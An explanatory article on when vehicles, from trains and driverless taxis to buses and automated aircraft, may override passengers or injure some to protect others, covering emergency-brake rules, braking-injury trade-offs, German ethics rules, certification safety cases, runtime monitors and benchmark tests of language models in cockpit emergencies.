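Passengers have much less authority than pilots and drivers, but a passenger may be the only person who knows that someone is caught in a door or that a carriage is filling with smoke. Designers have to decide when a vehicle may override a passenger's request and when it may injure passengers to prevent something worse. For example, a bus that brakes hard enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian can throw standing passengers to the floor.

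### Pulling the emergency handle on a train

On many older trains, the brakes came on as soon as a passenger pulled the emergency handle. The EU's current specification for passenger trains (EUR-Lex, 2025) requires immediate braking only at platforms. Elsewhere, the handle first alerts the driver. These are fixed rules with no learned component.

| | At a platform or leaving it | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
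| What the handle does | Brakes the train to a complete stop at once | Alerts the driver with a light and a sound |
| If the driver does nothing | The train stops anyway | Braking starts after 9 to 11 seconds |
| When the driver can cancel the braking | Only after the train has stopped | At any time |

The difference reflects what is likely to have gone wrong. As a train pulls out, a passenger's coat or arm may be stuck in a door, and the injury gets worse with every metre the train moves. The specification treats a failure to stop the train then as something that could kill a person. Stopping also does little harm at that point, because the train is moving slowly and people can step out onto the platform.

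A train travelling between stations at 160 km/h covers about 440 metres in ten seconds, and the driver may know that it is about to enter a tunnel or cross a bridge. If the train stops in a tunnel, smoke can collect there and rescuers may need a long time to reach it. In October 1995, almost 300 people died when a burning metro train stopped in a tunnel in Baku, Azerbaijan. On a bridge, passengers who climb down may have nowhere to stand except the other track. BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* therefore says that one of the system's aims is to let the driver "keep the train moving" or stop at a safe location. Railway News' *Europe’s Smart Rail Alarms* adds that after an override the train will brake automatically at the next safe point, but the EU text contains no such rule, and the driver decides where to stop.

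It can be right to keep a train moving after passengers raise the alarm. When they did so during a knife attack on a London-bound train on 1 November 2025, the driver and signaller brought the train into Huntingdon station, where police and ambulances could reach it. Stopping in open country would have left the passengers shut in with the attacker.

A train can also keep going when it should stop. On 3 June 1998, part of a broken wheel came up through the floor of a German high-speed train. A passenger went to find the conductor instead of pulling the handle, and the conductor wanted to see the damage before stopping the train. It derailed at Eschede, killing 101 people. The ten-second rule covers a driver who does not respond to an alarm, but not one who acknowledges it and then misjudges it. The driver needs to find out quickly what the passenger has seen, so the specification requires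 a voice link to the place where someone pulled the handle, or to other staff if any are on board.

Passengers can't cancel the alarm, so an attacker can't silence it. Passengers can leave the train against the crew's wishes by using the emergency release on each door. The release works below 10 km/h, or at any speed if operating it takes at least two separate actions.

### What passengers can command when there is no crew

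A metro without drivers needs someone else to answer the alarm, and the European standard for urban rail, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, allows the voice link to run to an operations control centre. Driverless taxis use a similar arrangement. A Waymo passenger can call a support agent, change the destination or ask the car to pull over. When asked to pull over, the car looks for a suitable place to stop instead of braking where it is. Waymo does not let passengers sit in the driver's seat.

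Passengers have less control in a pilotless air taxi than in a driverless car. EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft that China certified in 2023, has no flight controls on board, and staff on the ground supervise it. An aircraft cannot pull over, so the nearest equivalent to a car's stop button is a request to land early.

The table gives a workable set of responses for both kinds of vehicle. It is a proposal, and no regulator has adopted it.

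| Passenger's request | Driverless taxi | Pilotless air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pull over at the next safe place; stop in the lane only if continuing is more dangerous | Land at the nearest suitable site |
| Get out | Open the doors once stationary, with a warning about traffic | Open the doors on the ground, once the rotors have stopped |
| Change destination | Accept within the service area | Accept if there is enough energy in reserve and a free landing site |
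| Talk to a person | Always accept | Always accept |
| Take the controls | Refuse | Refuse |

Such commands have fallen short in several incidents. In one, widely reported in January 2025, a passenger on his way to an airport in Arizona filmed his Waymo repeatedly circling a car park. The support agent told him she could not control the car. An agent who can hear a frightened passenger but cannot stop the car offers little protection. The car's own stop button should work without a phone signal.

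In January 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks, and its passenger got out and ran as a train approached. If the doors had stayed locked until the car found a proper stopping place, the passenger would have been trapped in front of the train. On 31 March 2026, a system failure in Wuhan stopped about 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu. Some stopped on elevated roads, where passengers could open the doors but had nowhere safe to walk. A right to get out was of little use to these passengers, who needed someone to close the lane and collect them.

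People outside the car can also threaten passengers. One passenger said that in San Francisco in early 2026, a man beat on the windows of a Waymo and threatened to kill the people inside, while the car stayed where it was because he was standing too close. A car should refuse an order to drive at a person, even from a passenger in danger, because it cannot reliably distinguish an attacker from a drunk pedestrian or a police officer. It could still reverse, keep the doors locked against anyone outside and connect the passenger to the police. A human taxi driver would probably have edged forward until the man moved. It is hard to say whether a car should ever be allowed to do the same, but that decision is better left to a remote operator with a clear view of the street than to a fixed rule.

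### When a refusal is paternalism

Paternalism means restricting a person's choice for that person's own good. A passenger can argue with a taxi driver who won't let her out, but not with a rule that engineers wrote years earlier. The philosopher Jason Millar (2014) argues in *Technology as moral proxy* that a device that settles a moral question for its user acts as that person's proxy. He compares it with the people who make medical decisions for patients. A healthcare proxy is supposed to decide as the patient would have wanted, and a doctor who ignores a patient's wishes does wrong even when the treatment works. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, disputes the common view that artefacts are morally neutral and that only designers and users deserve moral attention.

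In Millar's best-known example, a driverless car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls into the road. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argues that a designer who settles this in advance makes a life-or-death decision that belongs to the passenger.

Others object that such decisions are hidden. Schiaffonati's *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies* identifies opaque design choices as a problem, alongside the threat to human autonomy. *A Discussion about Moralising Technology*, a FutureLearn course page, calls this a democratic challenge because the design influences people "behind their backs".

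One reply is that a company that carries people for money owes them a duty of care. The passenger usually can't see what the sensors see, and may be drunk, asleep or a child. Making her wait 30 seconds for a lay-by only delays her choice. The duty can justify a short delay like this, but it can't justify carrying a sober adult to her original destination because the company would rather not stop.

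The other reply is that many refusals are not paternalistic, because they protect other people. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, endangers the people behind it, who haven't agreed to the risk. The lack of consent from others is also the weak point in Millar's tunnel case. A patient's proxy can refuse treatment for the patient but cannot consent to another patient's death. Similarly, the passenger may have a right to have the car hit the wall and kill him, but it's hard to see how he could have a right to have it hit the child instead.

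Millar's argument is much stronger where only the passenger bears the risk. Someone with chest pain may want to go straight to a hospital instead of waiting at the kerb for an ambulance. Someone who feels unsafe in the car may want to get out on a dark street that the company considers less safe than the car. If the car can stop without endangering anyone else, it should warn the passenger once and then comply.

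### How hard a bus can brake before people fall

A vehicle can also hurt passengers while working as designed. An emergency stop on a crowded bus can injure people even when the danger is real, because most passengers have no seat belt and many are standing. On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, a false sensor reading caused the injuries.

Laboratory tests reviewed in *Bus Safety Standard*, a study for Transport for London (Dodd, Knight and colleagues, 2022), suggest that people lose their balance very easily. In one test, 22 people stood on a moving belt with their feet together and without holding on. On average, they could keep their balance only up to an acceleration of 0.45 to 0.6 m/s², depending on which way they faced. Earlier research put the limit at about 1.5 m/s² for people holding a handgrip. Forward-facing seated passengers begin to slide off their seats at about 2.5 m/s², and an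 emergency stop can reach 9 m/s².

How suddenly the braking begins also matters. When researchers accelerated people at 1 m/s², 65% kept their balance if the acceleration built up gently, but only 2.5% did if it built up ten times as fast.

These laboratory limits are a good guide to comfortable driving but a poor basis for an emergency limit, because applying them directly to buses would predict far more injuries than occur. London buses slow down at 1 to 2 m/s² more than two billion times a year, yet operators record fewer than 1,000 passengers a year hurt by braking without a collision. In recordings from these buses, only about 6% of falls happened at 1 to 2 m/s², and almost three-quarters happened at 5 m/s² or more. Real passengers brace themselves, hold on or sit down, and a stumble does not usually injure them.

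SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, puts the risk of a fall in a bus or tram at 0.3 to 0.5 travellers per million kilometres, with older standing passengers at greater risk. It says hard braking is less common in public transport than in cars, partly because the vehicles are heavy and rails are smooth. Tram passengers benefit from less hard braking, but a tram also needs more room than a car to stop for a pedestrian.

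### One emergency stop, three braking limits

*The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard* (Knight, Dodd and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 48 fatal collisions involving London buses, 37 of which killed pedestrians. In about two-thirds of the pedestrian cases, less than a second passed between the moment the pedestrian became a recognisable danger and the impact.

Suppose a bus carrying 19 passengers, about the London average, is travelling at 25 mph when a pedestrian steps out one second ahead of it. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and braking at 5, 7 and 9 m/s² hurts 2%, 3% and 5% of passengers respectively. These percentages are invented, but Knight and colleagues found that about 2.5% of passengers were hurt in recorded incidents at 6 to 7 m/s².

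| Braking limit | Speed when the bus reaches the pedestrian | Expected number of passengers hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 15 mph | 0.38 |
| 7 m/s² | 9 mph | 0.57 |
| 9 m/s² | Stops about a metre short | 0.95 |

Full braking spares the pedestrian but injures 0.57 more passengers, probably slightly, than the lowest limit does. The system also brakes when there is no danger, and full braking then causes the extra injuries without protecting anyone. In the monetary values behind Dodd and colleagues' results, one serious injury equals about 13 slight ones. By those values, if the 15 mph impact would have seriously injured the pedestrian, full braking does more good than harm as long as there are fewer than about 22 false activations for each real one.

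### Pedestrians spared and passengers hurt in London

Knight and colleagues made a similar comparison for the whole London fleet, using a 400 km road trial and a small sample of recordings. They assumed one false activation for every 600,000 to 1 million km. For a system that could brake at 9 m/s², they predicted between 153 fewer and 241 more casualties a year, with almost all the additional casualties slightly injured. A limit of 7 m/s² looked safer.

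Dodd and colleagues repeated the work with more than a million kilometres of driving data and 300 recorded incidents. They found that drivers braked hard far more often than the short trial had suggested. Since the number of passengers injured each year had not changed, each hard stop must have injured fewer people than first estimated, and full braking became the best option on every measure.

| Braking limit | Deaths prevented a year | Serious injuries prevented | Slight injuries prevented |
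|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 2.0 | 29 | 24 to 85 |
| 7 m/s² | 2.2 | 29 to 30 | 59 to 91 |
| 9 m/s² | 2.4 | 30 to 31 | 69 to 109 |

These figures are a model's predictions, not results from buses in service, and they already subtract the passengers whom the system would hurt. One conversion in the study also looks wrong. Dodd and colleagues estimate that occupied buses brake at 8 to 9 m/s² once every 245,000 km, and describe this as 80 events a year. London's buses cover about 490 million km a year, which would make it 2,000. Eighty is roughly the ratio of this braking rate to the first study's estimate. Anyone reusing the model would need to check which number it used.

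Most of the total benefit goes to pedestrians. Bus passengers come out slightly worse off even if the system never activates wrongly, because it brakes harder than the average driver does before a collision with a pedestrian. Among the adult and elderly passengers hurt by braking, 74% were women, whereas men made up around half of the pedestrians hit by buses. Each age group still gains overall, since people who ride buses also cross roads. But for elderly women, the gain turns into a loss if false activations occur as often as once every 200,000 km. Dodd and colleagues suggest that a standard meant to leave no group worse off should require at least 300,000 km between false activations, and London's standard already required 600,000 km.

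Manufacturers have set different limits on automatic braking in buses. Mercedes advertised a city bus that brakes only partially when it detects an imminent collision. Volvo's City Brake first slows the bus and alerts the driver, then brakes fully if the driver does nothing (eMobility+, *London to Debut Volvo Electric Buses With Advanced Emergency Braking*, 2025). According to Volvo Buses' *Braking new ground* (2025), the first London buses with this system were due on the road late that year. The gentle first phase gives passengers a moment to grab a rail, and taking a step to stay upright needs about a second. In most of the fatal pedestrian collisions in the review, there was not a second to spare, so a system that always braked gently first would fail to protect the pedestrians it was built for.

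Protecting pedestrians is much easier while the bus is standing still. Transport for London plans to require a system that prevents a bus from moving off when a pedestrian or cyclist is immediately in front. SMMT, the British motor industry's trade body, gives 2030 as the date. The system overrides the driver completely, but a wrong activation only delays the passengers.

### The German ethics rules

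All these calculations add up injuries to different people, and some people think a machine should never do that. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Several of them apply here:

- A system must accept damage to property or harm to animals if that prevents injury to people.
- Engineers cannot write a standard answer to a true dilemma, such as one life against another.
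- When an accident is unavoidable, the system must not choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition.
- It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving forbids a vehicle to weigh human lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone.

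The last rule in the list resolves Millar's tunnel case fairly clearly, because the passenger has a part in creating the risk and the child does not. Emergency braking on a bus is less clear. It looks like general programming to reduce injuries, because the system doesn't pick a victim and brakes the same way whoever is on board. But the commission's explanation accepted such programming only if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Bus braking fails that test if the test covers only a particular journey, since the passengers are left slightly worse off. It does better if the test covers a person's whole life in the city, as a passenger on some days and a pedestrian on others, though the gains are still unequal.

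The second reading seems more sensible, because almost no safety measure helps everyone equally on every trip. But if a designer knows that the harm falls mainly on one group, such as older women standing near the doors, the operator should reduce that harm with more handrails, better seats and drivers who wait until people have sat down. The ban on choosing by age also means that a bus should not brake more gently for a pedestrian because its cameras have detected several elderly passengers. Braking more gently because the bus is full may be acceptable, since that depends on the number of passengers and not on who they are, but the German rules don't settle this.

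### What consent and notice passengers are owed

Passengers on a crowded bus do not consent to emergency braking. Unlike patients who consent to an operation, they have not been told the risks, and refusing to ride might mean losing a job. A public decision by an accountable authority, based on published evidence, is what justifies the braking. That authority should also publish how often the buses brake for no reason and how many people get hurt.

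It is still worth warning passengers when they can act on the warning. A sign that a bus may brake suddenly is useful if passengers can reach a rail. Before departing in a driverless taxi or pilotless aircraft, passengers should learn how to ask for a stop, which requests the vehicle will refuse and who will answer if they call. If the vehicle refuses a request, it should give the reason and say how long the wait will be, for example, "Stopping in 300 metres, no safe place here".

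A notice does not shift responsibility onto the passenger. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using its terms or a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A passenger hurt when a bus brakes because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle should be able to claim compensation, whatever the sign by the door said. There is a good case for also compensating passengers hurt in a justified stop, without requiring them to prove fault, because they were hurt by a stop made to protect somebody else.

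## Building the safety case

Before an authority lets a system override people, or hurt a few of them to protect others, it needs to see the argument and evidence for doing so. Engineers set these out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The example in this section is a hypothetical emergency-landing function for a small aircraft. It lands the aircraft when the pilot cannot, as Garmin Autoland does, but adds a camera and a learned component that locates the runway and checks that nothing is standing on it. Its performance figures are invented, but the limits it has to meet are the FAA's.

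### The claim and the operating domain

The aircraft is a single-engine turboprop weighing more than 6,000 pounds, with one pilot and up to five passengers. Under written rules, the function takes over when a passenger presses a button or the pilot fails to answer a series of prompts. The autopilot then follows a satellite-guided approach. Over the last two miles, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A conscious pilot can cancel the landing at any time.

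A testable safety claim for this function has two parts. The first is that, when the pilot is incapacitated, the function lands the aircraft without a death at least 90% of the time. The second is that, on every flight, its own failures stay within the FAA's limits for their severity. The claim has to be this specific because nobody could prove or refute a claim that the function "is safe".

The claim also needs an operating domain, which in this case is daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, a crosswind of no more than 15 knots, and a paved, snow-free runway at least 1,200 metres long with a published satellite approach.

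But pilots can also collapse at night, so the 90% has to count every emergency. If 92% of emergencies arise inside the domain and the function succeeds in 98% of those, it meets the target even if it never succeeds elsewhere. If the owners often fly at night and only 70% arise inside the domain, the minimum success rate falls to 69%. The applicant should also say what the function does outside its domain. The function should probably attempt a landing there by satellite guidance alone, because the alternative is a crash.

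### Classifying the hazards

The more harm a failure could do, the less often the FAA allows it to occur. The table combines the limits for large airliners in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) with those for small aircraft in the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011). Both documents are guidance on complying with the regulations. The figures are average probabilities per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Class I | Class II | Class III | Class IV | Large airliners |
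|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly more work, or possible injuries | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

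Class I typically covers aircraft with a single piston engine and a weight of up to 6,000 pounds. Class II covers other aircraft up to that weight, Class III covers heavier ones, and Class IV covers small commuter airliners. The example falls into Class III.

The limit on the probability of each catastrophic failure is a share of the total allowed for all such failures. For the lightest aircraft, the FAA started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. It attributed a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁵ an hour, and divided that among about ten potentially catastrophic failures, which gives about 10⁻⁶ for each. For large aircraft, the International Federation of Airworthiness describes a total of 10⁻⁷ an hour divided among 100 failures, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

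The law for small aircraft no longer refers to these classes. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced divisions by weight and engine with ones based on performance and risk. The current rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, requires only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and gives no figure. The FAA still lists the 2011 circular as active, but an applicant should agree on the numbers with the agency before designing to them.

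| Hazard | Example | Severity | Class III limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed activation | The pilot is unconscious, but an arm resting on a control keeps resetting the timer | Catastrophic in combination with the pilot's incapacity | 10⁻⁸ for the combination |
| Wrong activation | A healthy pilot misses the prompts | Major or hazardous, depending on how easily the pilot can recover | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ |
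| Wrong manoeuvre | The network mistakes a taxiway full of aircraft for the runway | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁸ |
| Failure to release control | The pilot presses the disconnect button and nothing happens | Catastrophic if the function is also flying dangerously | 10⁻⁸ |

In its guidance for large aircraft, the FAA assesses a protection system by the probability that the danger arises and the system fails at the same time. If pilots become incapacitated at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour and the system fails in 10% of cases, the two occur together at a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, which just meets the Class III limit. An airliner that depended on the system would need it to work 99% of the time. In the example, the system is added to an aircraft already approved to fly with one pilot, so if it fails to activate, the passengers are no worse off than they would be without it.

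Classifying a wrong activation is harder because its severity depends on how the pilot responds, which Boeing misjudged with MCAS. In its guidance, the FAA now asks applicants who rely on a pilot's response to verify that the system gives an alert, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA also says that calculating the probability of crew errors is not currently feasible. An applicant who wants the "major" classification therefore needs simulator trials with pilots who are not expecting the takeover.

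Under the FAA's rule for large aircraft, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For example, if the disconnect button works through one relay and the aircraft could crash when the relay sticks, the applicant has to add another way to disconnect.

### When a net benefit is not enough

Suppose the function is needed 10⁻⁷ times an hour and works in 90% of those cases. Suppose also that it activates wrongly 10⁻⁶ times an hour and that 1% of those activations end in a fatal crash.

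Fatal crashes averted: 10⁻⁷ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁸ an hour

Fatal crashes caused: 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour

In 100 million flight hours, the function would prevent nine crashes and cause one. It would therefore cause crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹. That rate is well below the limits for Class I and Class II, equal to the limit for Class III, and above the limit for Class IV. To meet the limit in every class, the function would have to activate wrongly a tenth as often, or pilots would have to recover from 99.9% of wrong activations.

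Refusing the function would leave eight more crashes in every 100 million hours, which is a serious objection to a fixed limit. But there are two good reasons to keep the limit. First, the function's benefit depends on how often it is needed, which is hard to measure. If it were needed only 10⁻⁸ times an hour, it would avert 9 × 10⁻⁹ crashes an hour and cause slightly more than that. Second, the harm from separate systems adds up. Ten functions that each caused 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour would use the whole safety budget of a large aircraft.

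The strict limit also applies to two-pilot airliners, where the benefit is smallest. If the second pilot would land safely after 99 of every 100 incapacitations, the function would be needed only 10⁻⁹ times an hour. The same equipment would then prevent 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ crashes an hour while still causing 10⁻⁸, or about 11 crashes for each one it prevented.

### The FAA's route for equipment that nobody requires

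The FAA has a simpler approval process for equipment that no regulation requires but that could make flying safer. It grew out of simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators in small aircraft, according to the FAA (2022). FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), the policy statement that sets out the process, relaxes several requirements:

- The manufacturer proposes the industry standard to which it will build the equipment, and the FAA can accept all or part of it.
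- The FAA can accept the manufacturer's signed statement of compliance, and does not have to audit its factory first.
- The manufacturer doesn't have to show that failures are rare. The evaluation assumes that the equipment will fail and asks whether the effect would be worse than minor.

In return, the manufacturer must state that the equipment doesn't replace anything the aircraft is required to carry, and that operators can't use it to justify flights they couldn't otherwise make. The approval covers the equipment but not its installation in a particular aircraft. The policy excludes large airliners and all unmanned aircraft.

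The landing function would not qualify, because a failure could fly the aircraft into a row of parked aircraft. If a failure could have effects worse than minor, the applicant has to go back to the ordinary safety assessment. Moving the controls does not by itself rule a product out, since autopilots are on the policy's list of eligible equipment.

That assessment is still more lenient toward optional equipment in one respect. The FAA's small-aircraft circular does not require such equipment to work in every condition, as long as its failure makes nobody less safe. This excuses some missed activations, so an applicant can admit that the landing function doesn't work in snow, but it doesn't excuse wrong activations.

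The manufacturer could divide the product and start with a display that recommends an airport and warns the pilot of an obstacle on the runway. The display might qualify for the simpler process if a wrong warning had only minor effects. The manufacturer could then collect evidence about the camera and the neural network for several years before asking for approval to let them guide the aircraft.

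### How a runtime monitor works

Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet demanding development standards. FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* explains that the work of checking such software rises exponentially with its complexity, and therefore recommends that each safety system handle only one danger, such as hitting the ground. A neural network that interprets images is too complex to check line by line, and EASA's early guidance excludes learned components from the two most critical grades.

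A runtime monitor offers a way around this. It is a simple, checked part that watches a complex one and replaces its output when a limit is about to be broken. ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), an industry standard, presents this as an alternative to proving the complex part safe during development, or as an addition to it. In the landing function, the monitor would work as follows:

1. The neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and the autopilot steers accordingly.
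2. The monitor calculates the same distance from satellite positioning and surveyed runway coordinates. It does not use the camera.
3. Several times a second, it predicts how far the aircraft would drift if the monitor took over now.
4. If the prediction reaches the limit, the monitor disconnects the network from the controls.
5. A rule-based fallback climbs away and flies a second approach by satellite guidance alone. The network stays disconnected for the rest of the flight.

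The switching condition in step 4 has to allow for the time and distance the fallback needs. Let y be the aircraft's distance from the centreline, v the speed at which it is drifting outward, t the delay before the fallback takes effect, and a the sideways acceleration with which it can stop the drift. The monitor should switch when:

y + vt + v² / (2a) ≥ Y

Here Y is the greatest safe distance from the centreline. The monitor must switch before a drifting aircraft reaches Y, because the aircraft needs room to recover. If Y is 10 metres, t is half a second and a is 1 m/s², an aircraft drifting at 2 m/s needs 3 metres to recover, so the monitor must switch at 7 metres. At 3 m/s, the monitor must switch at 4 metres.

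The fallback also has to be available when the monitor switches to it. Climbing away takes fuel, so the function should start its first approach with enough fuel for a second. Needless switching also delays treatment for a sick pilot.

NASA has tested monitors of this kind on small drones. Ancel (2022) gives the main design principles: the monitor must be independent of the system it watches, simpler than that system, and less likely to fail. In NASA's tests, that system was an ordinary commercial autopilot. Ancel (2024) describes later flights in which onboard software assessed dangers such as loss of control and directed the aircraft in response. These flights show that automatic responses can work in the air, but a drone campaign is far too short to establish a failure rate for passenger aircraft.

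If each monitor handles only one danger, two monitors may command opposite manoeuvres. A NASA project that combined ground avoidance, geofencing and forced landing addressed this with rules for when safety should come before the mission and when protecting human life should come before saving the aircraft. The landing function would need similar rules for when there is an obstacle on the runway and too little fuel for another approach.

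### When the monitor shares the fault

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave in surprising ways, but says the surrounding architecture prevents such behavior from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only for errors its monitor can detect.

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in one landing out of 10,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million landings. But if 5% of the network's dangerous errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, one gets through about once in 200,000 landings, or about 50 times as often.

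A runway database could be such a cause. If the network uses it to decide which runway to look for and the monitor uses it to calculate the centreline, one wrong entry could lead both to the same taxiway. The failure of a shared power supply or satellite receiver could also disable both. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent. Under that rule, a wrong database entry that could cause a crash would be unacceptable even if it were extremely rare.

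The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing visible during a normal landing. For hidden failures in large aircraft, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. Having the monitor test itself each time the aircraft starts up is an easy way to check it more often than that.

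### Evidence for the learned component

The monitor limits the damage the neural network can do, but the function still depends on the network to detect an obstacle on the runway, because satellite positioning cannot. The applicant therefore also needs evidence about the network itself. EASA calls its approach to providing this evidence "learning assurance". The University of York published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning, in 2021. UL 4600, a standard first issued in 2020 mainly for driverless vehicles, covers the safety case for the whole product.

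| Method | Evidence it demands | Example for the landing function |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Correct data that represent the operating domain, a controlled training process, and tests for accuracy, robustness and unintended behaviour | Results on runways that were absent from training, repeated on the computer that will fly |
| AMLAS | An argument that connects each hazard to a requirement on the model, and each requirement to data, training and independent verification | A maximum position error, with the calculation behind it |
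| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole product, an answer to long lists of known pitfalls, an independent assessment, and indicators that test the claims in service | An explanation of what happens if an insect covers part of the lens |

AMLAS starts from the hazard, so it is a good way to decide how accurate the network must be. If the runway is 30 metres wide, its edge is 15 metres from the centreline. The outer wheel is 2.5 metres from the middle of the aircraft, the autopilot may stray by 5 metres, and the designer wants to keep 3 metres in reserve. That leaves 4.5 metres for the network's error. A network with an average error of 1 metre could still fail this requirement if its error occasionally reached 20 metres.

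EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean used a visual landing system as one example of learning assurance. EASA lists the completeness of training data among the main difficulties. Even a million images, if they come from 50 airports, show only 50 airports' worth of runway markings and surroundings. The applicant should therefore set aside entire airports for testing. If the network works at all 300 randomly chosen airports that were not in its training data, the applicant can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of such airports.

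UL 4600 sets no numerical limit on accidents, so a developer could follow it and still miss the FAA's targets. But its lists of pitfalls are useful to an aviation applicant, because a probability calculation includes only the failures somebody has thought of. AMLAS and learning assurance focus on the model, so they would not reveal, for example, that an airline had trained its pilots to ignore the prompts.

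### Why testing alone cannot prove the claim

If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it gets through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need this probability to be no more than 5%:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any important change to the software would restart the count. The Class III limit of 10⁻⁸ would still take 300 million hours.

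It is much easier to show that the function helps than to show that it does no harm. If 29 test landings in a row succeed, the applicant can be 95% confident that the function works more than 90% of the time in those conditions. A manufacturer could run these tests in a week, but they would provide almost no evidence about wrong activations, which account for most of the risk.

The FAA's small-aircraft circular says that the sample in a certification flight test is too small to support probability values. The FAA instead expects the applicant to find and correct the root cause of every failure that affects safety. The guidance on large aircraft adds that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can list all the states the system could be in.

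The applicant can make the problem smaller by dividing the risk into parts. To show that wrong activations occur less than once in a million hours, the applicant could have a fleet fly for 3 million hours with the prompts switched on and the takeover disabled. With 2,500 aircraft each flying 300 hours a year, that would take four years. To show that fewer than 1% of wrong activations end in a crash, the applicant would need 299 simulated takeovers without a crash. Multiplying the two results gives 10⁻⁸ an hour, though at slightly lower confidence because both estimates are uncertain. This also assumes that the simulator reproduces the conditions in which wrong activations occur. If pilots mostly miss prompts while busy with an engine problem, trials in calm flight will underestimate the crash rate.

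Simulation can cheaply supply billions of hours of testing, but it covers only the dangers its designers included. It is most useful for finding failures and checking that a correction works.

### Recent tests of AI in emergencies

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, could help in a cockpit emergency. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper. The models read instruments and set switches, while a human pilot was assumed to control the flight path. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal without breaking any safety rule from the aircraft's handbook.

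The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts at only 53.4% of the tasks. Across all the models, 296 of 2,628 runs broke a safety rule. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a rule in only about 0.5% of its runs, but successfully completed the procedure in just 59.4% of them.

Two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals but left other required steps undone. In a closer analysis of four models, the most common failure was skipping a step that the model had performed in another run, or undoing a correct setting, without giving a reason. Other mistakes came from faulty reasoning. For example, one model treated an active electrical-fire warning as left over from a fire that had already gone out.

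Several models made some of the same mistakes. Yuan and colleagues identified 20 tasks from procedures in which at least three of the four models gave the same plausible but wrong reason for departing from the handbook. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80% on control tasks. A designer therefore can't assume that a second language model would be an independent monitor for the first.

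The models had no handbook or checklist to consult, so a well-designed assistant might do much better. The study also didn't compare them with human pilots. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator and let it retrieve passages from aircraft manuals and regulations. The system combined these passages with live flight data and weather to advise the pilot. This demonstration doesn't establish that pilots handle emergencies better with the advice.

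Neither study supports letting a language model control the landing function. A model could suggest an airport or find the right checklist, and a pilot would decide whether to follow the suggestion. If the model operates switches itself, it needs a rule-based monitor that blocks prohibited actions. It also needs some way to detect missing steps, because most monitors for dangerous actions would not detect them.

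In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars on public roads with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from the company. But 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate would take about 250 million miles without a death.

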